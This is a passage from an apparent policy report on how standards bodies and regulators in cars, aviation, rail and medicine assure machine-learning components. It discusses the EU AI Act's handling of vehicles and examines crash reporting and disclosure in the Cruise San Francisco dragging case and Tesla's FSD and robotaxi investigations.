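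Evidence and assessors vary too. Specialists from the car, aviation and public transport industries met in Germany in April 2024 and found that safety cases have no standard structure (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*). In March 2025 Britain and Germany told WP.29, the UN vehicle forum, that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI (UNECE's *AI* (2025)). The forum set up a working group to write guidance. A year later, Sweden was still asking for clarity on how authorities should assess AI.

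The premises are sound, but the conclusion also assumes that evidence about a detector in one industry has some weight in another.

### Aviation: a low ceiling on what a network may do

Under aviation standards, engineers are expected to trace code back to requirements, which they cannot do for a learned model in either an aircraft or a car. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, set up a joint committee to write a standard that addresses this problem. The standard will have two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324.

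A draft of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) that the committee presented to American regulators introduces the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need to run. Developers assure the constituent as a single item. Existing aviation standards still apply to the surrounding system and to ordinary software.

The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation. Aviation's development assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, for those with no effect on safety. The draft excludes models used at levels A and B, so the most serious failures it covers are those at level C, which may injure people but should not kill them.

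That limit would rule out the driverless taxi's pedestrian detector, at least as the only safeguard, because failing to detect a pedestrian can be fatal. An aircraft designer would normally give the network a smaller role and rely on conventional equipment for the rest. The taxi's developer has no conventional instrument that recognises people, so this approach is hard to copy on a city street.

The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. That month, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the committee's plans for companion documents through June 2027, including one on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

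The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on machine learning in a series of concept papers and published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists questions to put to an applicant: how the developer selected and labeled the data, whether the testing covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and how anyone will notice if performance declines after release. An assessor could ask the taxi's developer the same questions.

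One of EASA's principles would be particularly useful for cars. A software tool needs its own approval if a safety-related activity relies on its unchecked output, but may not need it if people independently check everything the tool produces. Suppose the taxi's developer uses software to draw boxes round pedestrians in its training images. The assessor can concentrate on the staff if they check every box, but if they check only one in a hundred, the developer also has to show that the labelling software is reliable.

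EASA is also turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation, Unmanned Airspace reported. By September 2026 the agency was moving towards those area-specific requirements (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

### Rail: obstacle detection without a route to approval

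A driverless train on an ordinary line needs cameras, radar and lidar, with software that uses them to detect people, vehicles and fallen objects. Haxthausen and colleagues reviewed Europe's rail standards in 2022 and found no guidance on verifying such software. The standards also ruled out AI for any function above safety integrity level (SIL) 1, the lowest of four. Automatic train protection, which stops a train from passing the point it has permission to reach, is at SIL 4. A newer software standard, EN 50716, has since appeared, so the 2022 review may be partly out of date.

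They also judged obstacle detection reliable only up to 120 km/h, which was enough for freight trains, metros and trams but not for high-speed trains.

In their proposed design, conventional software controls the train and decides when it must leave normal operation, while AI handles only tasks such as perception. If the train's position becomes uncertain, for example, the train slows down until it passes a beacon on the track. If it loses a vital function, a person takes over by remote control or a driver climbs aboard. Engineers can write by hand the rules for switching between these modes and certify them in the usual way.

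Haxthausen and colleagues then assessed the design against UL 4600, whose examples come mostly from cars. They concluded that assessors could use it to certify freight and metro trains, although the checklists would need revision and findings about road vehicles would not apply directly to trains. This is the most direct evidence that a standard can be used across industries, but the assessment was a thought experiment and no authority had to approve the design.

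### Medicine: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done the most to address retraining. A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. The FDA completed its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

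A plan has three parts. In a plan for software that flags suspected bleeding on brain scans, the manufacturer first describes the intended changes, such as retraining the network on images from new scanner models. It then sets out a protocol for collecting the data, retraining and testing, including the score that a new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. If a new version fails the test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The plan doesn't cover new intended uses.

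Car regulation has no close equivalent. A plan agreed in advance would specify which routine changes can go ahead without the fresh assessment that the UN rules require. It might let the taxi's developer add training images of wheelchair users, provided the new version did no worse on any group of pedestrians. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. A release like that would fall outside the plan, so someone outside the company would have to review it.

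Frequent releases make the tests in a plan less reliable. Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is not good enough. If the developer submits 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). The developer can also unintentionally tune the network to the test set by keeping changes that raise the score. A plan for cars would need stricter tests than a single approval does, and new test data at regular intervals. The brain-scan software has another advantage over the taxi because a doctor normally looks at the scan too.

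### The general layer

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a general functional safety standard, IEC 61508, for electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry. ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of it. A joint ISO and IEC group has been extending this cross-industry work to AI.

The group's first product was a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It classifies AI components by how much safety depends on them, from software that makes decisions inside a safety function to software that can't affect safety. It also sorts the technology into three classes by how far engineers can assure it. Existing standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

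The taxi's detector makes decisions inside a safety function, and its developer would presumably claim Class II. An assessor might put it in Class III if they doubted that testing could ever show that the camera and lidar fail independently. The report gives the developer and assessor shared terms for this disagreement but no way to settle it. The group has been drafting a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which can set requirements and has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

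Other general standards each deal with a single property. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep performing when the input changes. Connected Automated Driving's *2025 Gaps and Recommendations* (2025) gives the example of a detector that finds 90% of cars and must still find 90% at any time of day. One part of the series uses mathematical proof, and another, on statistical methods, was still in preparation in June 2025.

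The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing further standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises one, the law presumes that a product built to it meets the corresponding requirements. These standards are late and will not apply to cars in the way many people expect.

### How the AI Act leaves cars to type approval

The AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for high-risk AI on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. An annex to the Act divides product laws into two sections. The requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as medical devices. Only a few articles of the Act apply to products under Section B, which include cars, trains and aircraft, so the requirements don't directly cover a car's pedestrian detector, even though its failure could kill someone. For these products, the requirements have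 to be introduced later through each industry's own law.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law in force since 27 July 2026, kept this division but moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also postponed the requirements for Section A products by a year.

| Product | How the high-risk requirements reach it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Through future type-approval rules | None ("in due course") |
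| Trains | Through future rail rules | None ("in due course") |
| Aircraft | Through EU aviation rules, which EASA is drafting | None ("in due course") |
| Machinery, such as forklift trucks | Through changes to the Machinery Regulation | 2 August 2028 |
| Medical devices | Directly, alongside medical-device law | 2 August 2028 |

Under the amended Article 2(2), the high-risk requirements are not among the articles that apply to vehicles under type approval. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, misreads this in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), which lists vehicle safety components among the products that must comply by 2 August 2028.

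For cars, the main change is a new article that lets member states allow trials of Section B products in real conditions to check them against the Act's high-risk requirements, as long as the states first set up a framework with safeguards. A carmaker could therefore test a detector against requirements that don't yet bind it. The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component by excluding AI used only for comfort or efficiency. This shouldn't affect a pedestrian detector, since anything whose failure endangers people still counts.

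The transfer of machinery from a general law to sector rules shows what can go wrong with such a move. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift truck whose AI emergency braking fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were to blame. They object that the rules for machinery will be unsettled until the Commission writes the new safeguards, and that standards can't create protections missing from the law.

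The wait for replacement rules is a limited loss for machinery, because the high-risk requirements were not yet in force there and the replacement has the same deadline as Section A. The Commission may miss that deadline. Cars are in a weaker position because they have no deadline at all.

### The same detector on a taxi and a train

Suppose the taxi's developer sells its camera network to a company that runs driverless freight trains at up to 100 km/h. The figures for the train are invented, like those for the taxi.

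Distance is the first difficulty. The taxi's detector must start finding people at about 53 metres. If the train brakes at 0.7 m/s², it needs

v²/(2a) = 27.8²/1.4 ≈ 550 metres

to stop, and another 17 metres for the six frames in which the tracker confirms a detection. That makes about 570 metres, or 11 times as far. With the taxi's camera, someone 60 pixels tall at 53 metres would be less than 6 pixels tall at 570. Li and colleagues left out anyone under 50 pixels when they tested pedestrian detectors.

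A longer lens restores the person's size in the image but narrows a 60-degree view to about 6 degrees. On a curve with a radius of one kilometre, the track 570 metres ahead is about 16 degrees to one side, which is outside the narrower view. The train therefore needs several cameras or one that turns, and the network needs retraining on their images.

Exposure changes the required miss rate. The taxi meets someone in its path every 100 km. Say the train does so every 10,000 km, because people are seldom on the track except at level crossings and engineering works. If both vehicles may miss one person per 10 million km, the limits are:

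| | Encounters | Permitted misses by the whole system | Failure-free encounters needed | Distance to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 1 per 100 km | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 million km |
| Train | 1 per 10,000 km | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 million km |

The train's detector can fail a hundred times as often per encounter as the car's, but proving it in normal service takes just as much driving, so the train company would have to stage most of its encounters with dummies.

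The tolerable risk may also differ between the two vehicles. A train can derail if it hits a lorry on a level crossing, so a rail authority might set a stricter limit for large obstacles, and the pedestrian tests provide no evidence about those. The safe response to a failure differs too. Stopping is fairly safe for a train because the signals hold back the one behind. A taxi that stops in a traffic lane relies on other drivers to notice it, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of stopping.

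| Evidence about the taxi's detector | Value for the train |
|---|---|
| Data quality: an audit of a sample of labels | Holds for any taxi images that the train company reuses, and the same procedure works for new ones |
| Robustness: detection with blur, noise or dirt on the lens | The procedure transfers, but the company must repeat the tests after retraining |
| Version control: records linking each release to its data, code and test results | The record-keeping system transfers almost entirely |
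| ODD: streets, speeds and weather | Doesn't transfer |
| Exposure: how often someone is in the way | Doesn't transfer |
| Tolerable risk: the permitted number of misses | Doesn't transfer |
| Safe stopping state: what to do after a failure | Doesn't transfer |

The taxi and the train can share mainly procedures and few measurements, so nobody should expect a certificate for the taxi's detector to be valid on the train. Sharing procedures is still worthwhile, because the train company doesn't have to invent a way to audit labels, and an assessor who has already examined the developer's record-keeping can go straight to the track tests.

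### The case against general standards

A rule general enough for every industry may be too vague for any applicant to fail. Billeter and colleagues have written a general certification scheme with 44 objectives for reliability alone. One objective requires the applicant to define suitable performance measures and the expected performance, and to justify the choice. An applicant could meet it with a low target and a well-written justification.

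Their building-site example shows how poor a detector such wording could allow. Only 456 of about 15,000 labelled vehicles are mobile cranes, and 5% of the images are for testing, which leaves about 23 cranes in the test set. Even if the detector found all 23, the three-over-n formula could only put its miss rate for cranes below about 13%. A detector that missed every crane could still find 97% of the vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 also sets no thresholds, even though it covers only road vehicles, so a standard for all industries is unlikely to be more specific.

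General rules can also duplicate existing ones. The EU gave overlap with the Machinery Regulation as a reason for moving machinery to Section B. Britain and Germany warned the UN forum that general AI rules may not suit the car industry. Connected Automated Driving found that existing general AI standards give too little guidance specific to driving, especially on validation in the field and measuring performance in uncertain conditions.

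Shared standards could also cause delay, because if every sector had to agree before any could act, all would have to wait for the slowest. The EU postponed its high-risk requirements partly because the supporting standards were not ready. The first parts of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998, but carmakers did not get their own version, ISO 26262, until 2011. Aviation's joint committee has spent about seven years on ED-324, even though it serves only one industry.

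A shared standard can also spread a mistake. If car, rail and aviation engineers all use the same list of hazards and it omits reflective clothing, all three groups may miss a problem that one of them might have noticed when writing its own rules. Even with a shared standard, commercial secrecy limits what the industries can learn from one another. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that companies tend to treat training data as a competitive advantage.

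### Common evidence, separate thresholds

A two-layer standard would address some of these objections. The common layer would specify what evidence a developer must present and how to present it. In the second layer, each industry would decide how good the results have to be.

The specialists who met in Germany tried something close to this when they sketched a generic obstacle detector with two different sensors, a component that combines their results and possibly a checker. They agreed on requirements that would apply in any industry. For example, engineers must understand how each sensor fails, and the system must detect when it is outside the conditions it was designed for. The required detection rate and integrity level would depend on the application. However, the specialists had no agreed way to score such a design, and they warned against claiming without proof that two components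 are different.

A common layer would therefore need firmer rules than the general documents now contain. It could require every developer to:

- report the number of test cases and misses separately for each important group and condition
- state the confidence level of each result, and which software version produced it
- have outsiders check a random sample of labels, and publish the error rate to the assessor
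- measure how often two sensors miss the same object before claiming that they fail independently
- state in advance which changes will trigger a new assessment

None of these rules sets a pass mark, but an applicant could clearly break any of them. The building-site developer would have to report that its claim about cranes was based on 23 examples. The taxi and the train could then use the same form, with a limit of 1 in 100,000 for one and 1 in 1,000 for the other.

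EASA is already building two layers within aviation, starting with general specifications and then adding rules for each area. It sees more value in authorities sharing common questions, terms and expectations about evidence than in others copying its system unchanged. TS 22440 would be a natural place for the layer shared across industries, if its requirements turn out to be specific enough.

The design does little about delay unless sectors can act before the general standard is ready. Car regulators have no reason to wait for TS 22440 before asking for miss rates by group. They could adopt such rules now, and the general standard could later incorporate whatever works. The FDA's change plans are an obvious candidate to move in the other direction, into car rules. The common layer should also stay short, because each addition gives a sector another reason to ask for an exemption, as the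 machinery industry's removal from Section A showed.

Under a two-layer system, each sector would also still have to make the hardest decision itself. A common form can show that a detector misses 1 child in 500 at night, but a car regulator still has to decide whether that is acceptable, and European type-approval law sets no deadline for that decision.

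## Cruise and Tesla: crash investigations and withheld information

Regulators depend on the company that built a car for most of the facts they use to judge it. In October 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), left the worst part of a crash out of its reports to the federal government. Tesla's dispute is mainly about what the public may see. It filed crash reports on its robotaxis but asked NHTSA to keep the descriptions of what happened confidential.

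### The collision in San Francisco

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed Fifth Street against a pedestrian signal and paused in the road. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h without braking and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise (2024) published two investigations of what followed, both of which it had paid for. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials.

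The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when it was about 6.5 metres away and travelling at 30 km/h. It began braking 0.25 seconds before the impact and had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her and that a human driver probably couldn't have.

That is convincing for human drivers, who typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and would then have needed another second to stop, but it is less convincing for the software. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the second collision, and Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the second collision would have been early enough. The software therefore had about two seconds in which to start braking. It was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent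 with a collision, but it planned its route without considering that they might collide.

The car ran over the woman and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Its collision software then calculated the point of impact from the last tracked position of the object it had hit. She was lying so low that the lidar could detect only a raised leg. The leg pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact but to pull over after a side impact.

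The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it moved off to find somewhere to stop. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 km/h. One camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

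The changing labels helped cause the Tempe crash, but in San Francisco the label made no difference after the impact because the collision software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a person. The software applied its rule for people but had the wrong position for the pedestrian.

On 7 November Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. The company said the updated version would have kept the car stationary, according to *Automated Driving System* (2025), NHTSA's closing summary of its investigation.

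### What Cruise told officials

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who were about to brief officials. The briefers planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and answer questions, without raising the dragging themselves. Each audience's understanding therefore depended largely on how well the internet connection played the video.

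| Audience | What Cruise first showed them |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman |
| NHTSA | A video call in which the footage stopped at the impact, then the full video by upload that afternoon |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed. All but one of the Cruise staff on the call said they played the full video, over a poor connection, but the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop |
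| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging |

During the NHTSA call, someone remarked that a car should never drive on while a person is trapped beneath it, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that its car had done so. Witnesses disagree about whether a Cruise engineer or a NHTSA official made the remark first.

About an hour after uploading the full video, Cruise filed the written report that federal rules required within a day. The report left out the dragging, although the form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal who drafted it said he didn't know about the dragging, but company policy required approval from a senior lawyer who did know. In its follow-up report a week later, Cruise stated that it had nothing to add. It first described the dragging in writing to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM had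 pressed it to do so. By then the DMV, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, had suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

Whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone is still debatable. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 people and found no proof that Cruise did. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. But Cruise and GM were the firm's clients, and it didn't interview any of the regulators' officials. The firm also heard second-hand that an employee had said "we dodged a bullet" after the DMV call.

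In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That admission carries more weight than the finding of a law firm Cruise had hired, although it was part of a settlement and no court tested the evidence. Cruise probably did not plan to hide the dragging from NHTSA altogether, since it sent the agency the full video the same day, but its written reports are harder to excuse.

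Cruise paid $500,000 under that settlement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks its terms within three years. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, fined it $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

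### What the rules require companies to report

Cruise filed its written reports under the Standing General Order that NHTSA issued in June 2021. The order requires companies to report certain crashes if an ADS or a driver-assistance system that both steers and controls speed was active within 30 seconds of the crash. In 2023 a company had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and update the report on the tenth day.

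An amendment in June 2025 extended the one-day deadline to five days. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle needed towing but there was no serious injury, airbag deployment or collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* welcomed the programme's survival, but objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did little about companies that under-report.

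Federal agencies need White House approval to keep collecting this kind of information. In May 2026, after receiving 14 public comments, NHTSA asked for approval to continue for another three years. Companies were still filing reports in September.

The order divides the facts about a crash roughly as follows.

| Availability | Facts |
|---|---|
| Published | Company, vehicle model, month, city, weather, speed and the severity of any injury |
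| Left out of the public version if the company claims confidentiality | The narrative, the software version and whether the car was within its ODD |
| Left out for privacy | Exact location and personal details |
| Not required by the order | Miles driven, fleet size, near misses, traffic violations without a crash, and a record of what the software perceived |

NHTSA can demand much of the data in the last row when it investigates a company. In the Cruise case it analysed 2,759 incident reports, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Only five of those conflicts were collisions, so a database of crashes would have left out more than 99% of them. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement that included the $1.5 million payment, also required Cruise to report its mileage by postal district, its main software updates, its known traffic violations (including those that police had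 not ticketed) and the measures it used to judge its own safety. NHTSA asked for these data only after Cruise had filed incomplete reports.

California had a crash form with space for a narrative, but Cruise concluded it didn't have to file one. The form applied to cars with a testing permit, and the car in the crash had a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer a commercial service. Cruise sent the DMV only a form about insurance. The state also required companies with testing permits to report their yearly mileage and their disengagements, which are times when a test driver took over or the system handed back control. The public therefore got more detail about cars being tested than about cars already carrying paying passengers.

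### Tesla's supervised system in poor visibility

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite the name, the driver has to watch the road at all times. Tesla's robotaxis are a separate service that uses an ADS.

Both rely on cameras. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argues that people drive with their eyes and that extra sensors can make a car less safe, because the software has to choose which sensor to rely on when their readings conflict.

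A camera-only system is vulnerable when its cameras can't see clearly, so Tesla's cars have software that is meant to detect when glare or dust obscures the view and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating that software in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system either gave no warning or gave one just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which the system had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

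Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have affected three of them, which suggests that the other six would have happened anyway. NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had installed the update or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of processing the cameras' signals eliminates the problem of glare.

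On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, and the agency added six more recent incidents to it. NHTSA had announced no outcome by September, when Reuters described the case in *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), published in Claims Journal. The agency is also investigating more than 50 reports of traffic violations by cars using FSD. Tesla says its system requires "fully attentive" drivers.

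The nine crashes suggest that the software often failed to detect when its cameras could no longer see the road. When this happens in a supervised car, the driver gets no warning to take over. A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so it would have to slow down or stop by itself. NHTSA's analysis covers only the supervised system, and the robotaxis may behave differently. The crashes don't show that cameras are worse than human eyes, since glare also dazzles people and nobody has published how far these cars drove in it. They also don't show that radar would have prevented the crashes, although radar works in glare and dust.

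### Counting crashes in supervised Teslas

Tesla reported a record 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). These figures cover both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. They include crashes that the software didn't cause, because the order requires a report whenever the system was active in the 30 seconds before the crash.

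In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical newsletter, Motorhead (2026) found that airbag crashes away from highways had risen by 186% in a year, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026. The crash rate would not have changed if Tesla's customers had also driven 186% further on those roads with the systems on. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than mileage, but had to rely on Tesla's mileage figures.

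Comparing carmakers on these counts is also risky. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically. Carmakers whose cars don't do this may never hear about some of their crashes. But Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying FSD crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

Tesla publishes its own comparison of FSD with human drivers. Two Democratic senators criticised it in a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026). Drawing on a Reuters investigation, they wrote that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a broader federal category that includes milder crashes. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before the car hits it, the crash appears in NHTSA's data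 but not in Tesla's. The longer federal window has the opposite fault, since it includes crashes in which the driver had been in full control for 25 seconds.

### The robotaxi narratives

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Electrek reported that for most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to withhold the narrative in every crash report, while Waymo, Zoox and others let NHTSA publish theirs. Tesla released all 17 narratives in May 2026. Electrek, often a critic of the company, concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes.

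The narratives also revealed that remote operators had been driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. While the narratives were secret, an outsider would naturally have blamed the software for both, so the secrecy made Tesla's ADS look worse. It also hid how the company used remote drivers.

Tesla has given commercial reasons for confidentiality. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a letter about a NHTSA audit of late crash reports, calls the marked material proprietary and relies on the federal Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information. In a 2025 court case over a newspaper's request for crash data, Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked.

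Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that some such redactions appeared to cover more than business secrets, according to Torque News' *Tesla's 18 ADS Crash Reports All Contain Same 47 Words*. NHTSA's chief counsel can reject a claim of confidentiality.

The May release covered only the driverless service. In June the senators were still complaining that Tesla redacted its reports on FSD crashes. Tesla also requested confidentiality when NHTSA asked in July 2025 how many robotaxis it was running, and no public version of its answer was available, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). NHTSA has since published its own estimate of about 1,000.

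### A pothole in Dallas

One of the narratives available since then shows how little a published report can explain. In September 2026 a Tesla robotaxi with two passengers drove over a pothole near roadworks in Dallas at about 29 mph (47 km/h), and one passenger reported seeking medical care. The summary in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online register of such reports, contains little else.

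At least three explanations fit. The software may not have detected the pothole. It may have detected a dark patch and classified it as a shadow or a repair. Or it may have recognised the pothole and driven over it because the roadworks left no room to steer round it. An investigator needs the object list and planned path from the last few seconds before the impact to tell which is correct.

The report also doesn't show whether such crashes are common. One crash that month would be a rate of 20 per million miles if Tesla's robotaxis drove 50,000 miles in Dallas, but only two per million if they drove 500,000. Even if the mileage were known, a single crash would be weak evidence of the true rate, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about a fortieth of the observed rate to 5.6 times it. Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can at least calculate its crash rates. Mileage wouldn't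 explain why this car hit the pothole, though.

The Cruise crash had the same difficulty. NHTSA would have learned from a complete narrative that the car dragged the woman. But only the car's tracking data could show that the software had placed her at its side, and only the map data could show why the software didn't accept the lane the car was already in.

### Secrecy, privacy and outside checks

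Cruise's release of Exponent's report is good evidence that a company can explain a crash without giving away its design. The public version blacks out the details of the sensors, the planning software and the rules for ranking collisions, but a reader can still follow the causes from the first impact to the final stop. An investigation like that is too expensive to repeat every time a car hits a pothole. It would cost much less to have companies answer a few standard questions about whether the software detected the object, how it classified it, and what it planned to do. Hundreds of exact detection distances might reveal a system's range to competitors, so NHTSA could keep those confidential and publish the rest.

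Privacy is a strong reason to withhold images of an injured person, a passenger's name or an exact address, but not to leave out what the car did. According to Quinn Emanuel's witnesses, Cruise's chief executive wanted to show journalists only four seconds of video, partly so that they wouldn't see the woman's injuries. Cruise could still have told them in writing that the car had moved another 20 feet.

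Companies can reply that safety doesn't depend on publishing the confidential text, because NHTSA sees it. The Cruise case partly supports this argument, since NHTSA watched the full video, noticed the dragging and opened an investigation within two weeks without help from the public.

But two of the four incidents in that investigation came from social media. The cars had come too close to pedestrians without hitting them, so the order didn't require a report. Similarly, in October 2026 NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petitioner sent three video links, and there had been no crash to report. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

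Tesla is right that a crash rate for each software version would help competitors, which makes this argument the hardest to answer. But researchers would need the same figure to find out whether an update had made the cars more dangerous. NHTSA might satisfy both Tesla and researchers by publishing version numbers and mileage after a year. Most cars would be running newer software by then, and outsiders could still check whether the old updates had worked.

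## Proposals to publish how self-driving cars learn and are tested

The crash reports that companies file contain little about how the software learned to drive. Outsiders rarely know which streets a company filmed for its training data, which people its staff labelled as pedestrians or which tests the latest release passed. Several proposals would have companies disclose these facts without waiting for a crash.

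### What companies could disclose

| Information | Who needs it | What is public now |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and gaps of the training data | Researchers and regulators, to see which people and conditions the software has rarely met | Little. Waymo releases a research dataset, but that isn't an account of everything its cars learn from |
| Labelling rules | People whom the rules might leave out, such as wheelchair users | Mainly the rules for research datasets |
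| Test scenarios, with results by condition | Regulators and researchers, to compare a company's claims with its evidence | Studies that companies choose to publish, with no common format |
| Known limits | Passengers and other road users | Some, in state permits and recall reports |
| Changes at each update | Regulators, schools and emergency services | Mostly changes that correct a defect, in recall reports |
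| The safety case | Regulators and assessors in full, everyone else in summary | Outlines from some developers, without most of the evidence |

Waymo publishes more than most self-driving car companies. In *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026), Fung, Kilander and Shannon of the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, call its safety data "one of the most extensive public views" of the subject, but note that the company reports the data itself. The data cover outcomes, so a wheelchair user can learn from them that Waymo's cars seldom injure anyone, but not how many wheelchair users the company included in its tests.

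Operating limits are easier to publish. NHTSA gives an example in *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025). When California approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes system that drives without supervision, the state announced that the system could operate only on highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h). The permit excludes construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Any driver can understand these limits, and publishing them reveals nothing about how the system works.

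### Who learns from a crash

Jack Stilgoe, a social scientist at University College London, argued early on for wider disclosure in *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*. He begins with a crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla using Autopilot drove into a white lorry crossing its path and killed the driver, Joshua Brown. The public learned of the crash from a Tesla blog post almost two months later. When NHTSA finished its investigation, it mainly recommended that drivers read their manuals. By then, Tesla had already changed the software in its cars over the air.

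Tesla's data showed investigators that the car hadn't detected the lorry. But an NTSB staff member said in 2017 that the data were "not sufficient to let us know why", according to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Stilgoe calls this the "privatization of learning". The company gathers data from its customers' cars, decides what went wrong and changes the software, while regulators, rival companies and the public learn much less. He contrasts it with social learning, meaning how a society and its institutions make sense of something new. His model is aviation, where investigators work by the slogan "anybody's accident is everybody's accident".

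He gives the example of Tesla, which claimed that its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot by the end of 2016. The report it filed in California for that year covered four test cars and 550 miles, or about one reported mile for every two million driven on Autopilot. The comparison is a little unfair because California asked only about tests of self-driving systems, and Autopilot isn't one, but Tesla was learning from both sets of miles.

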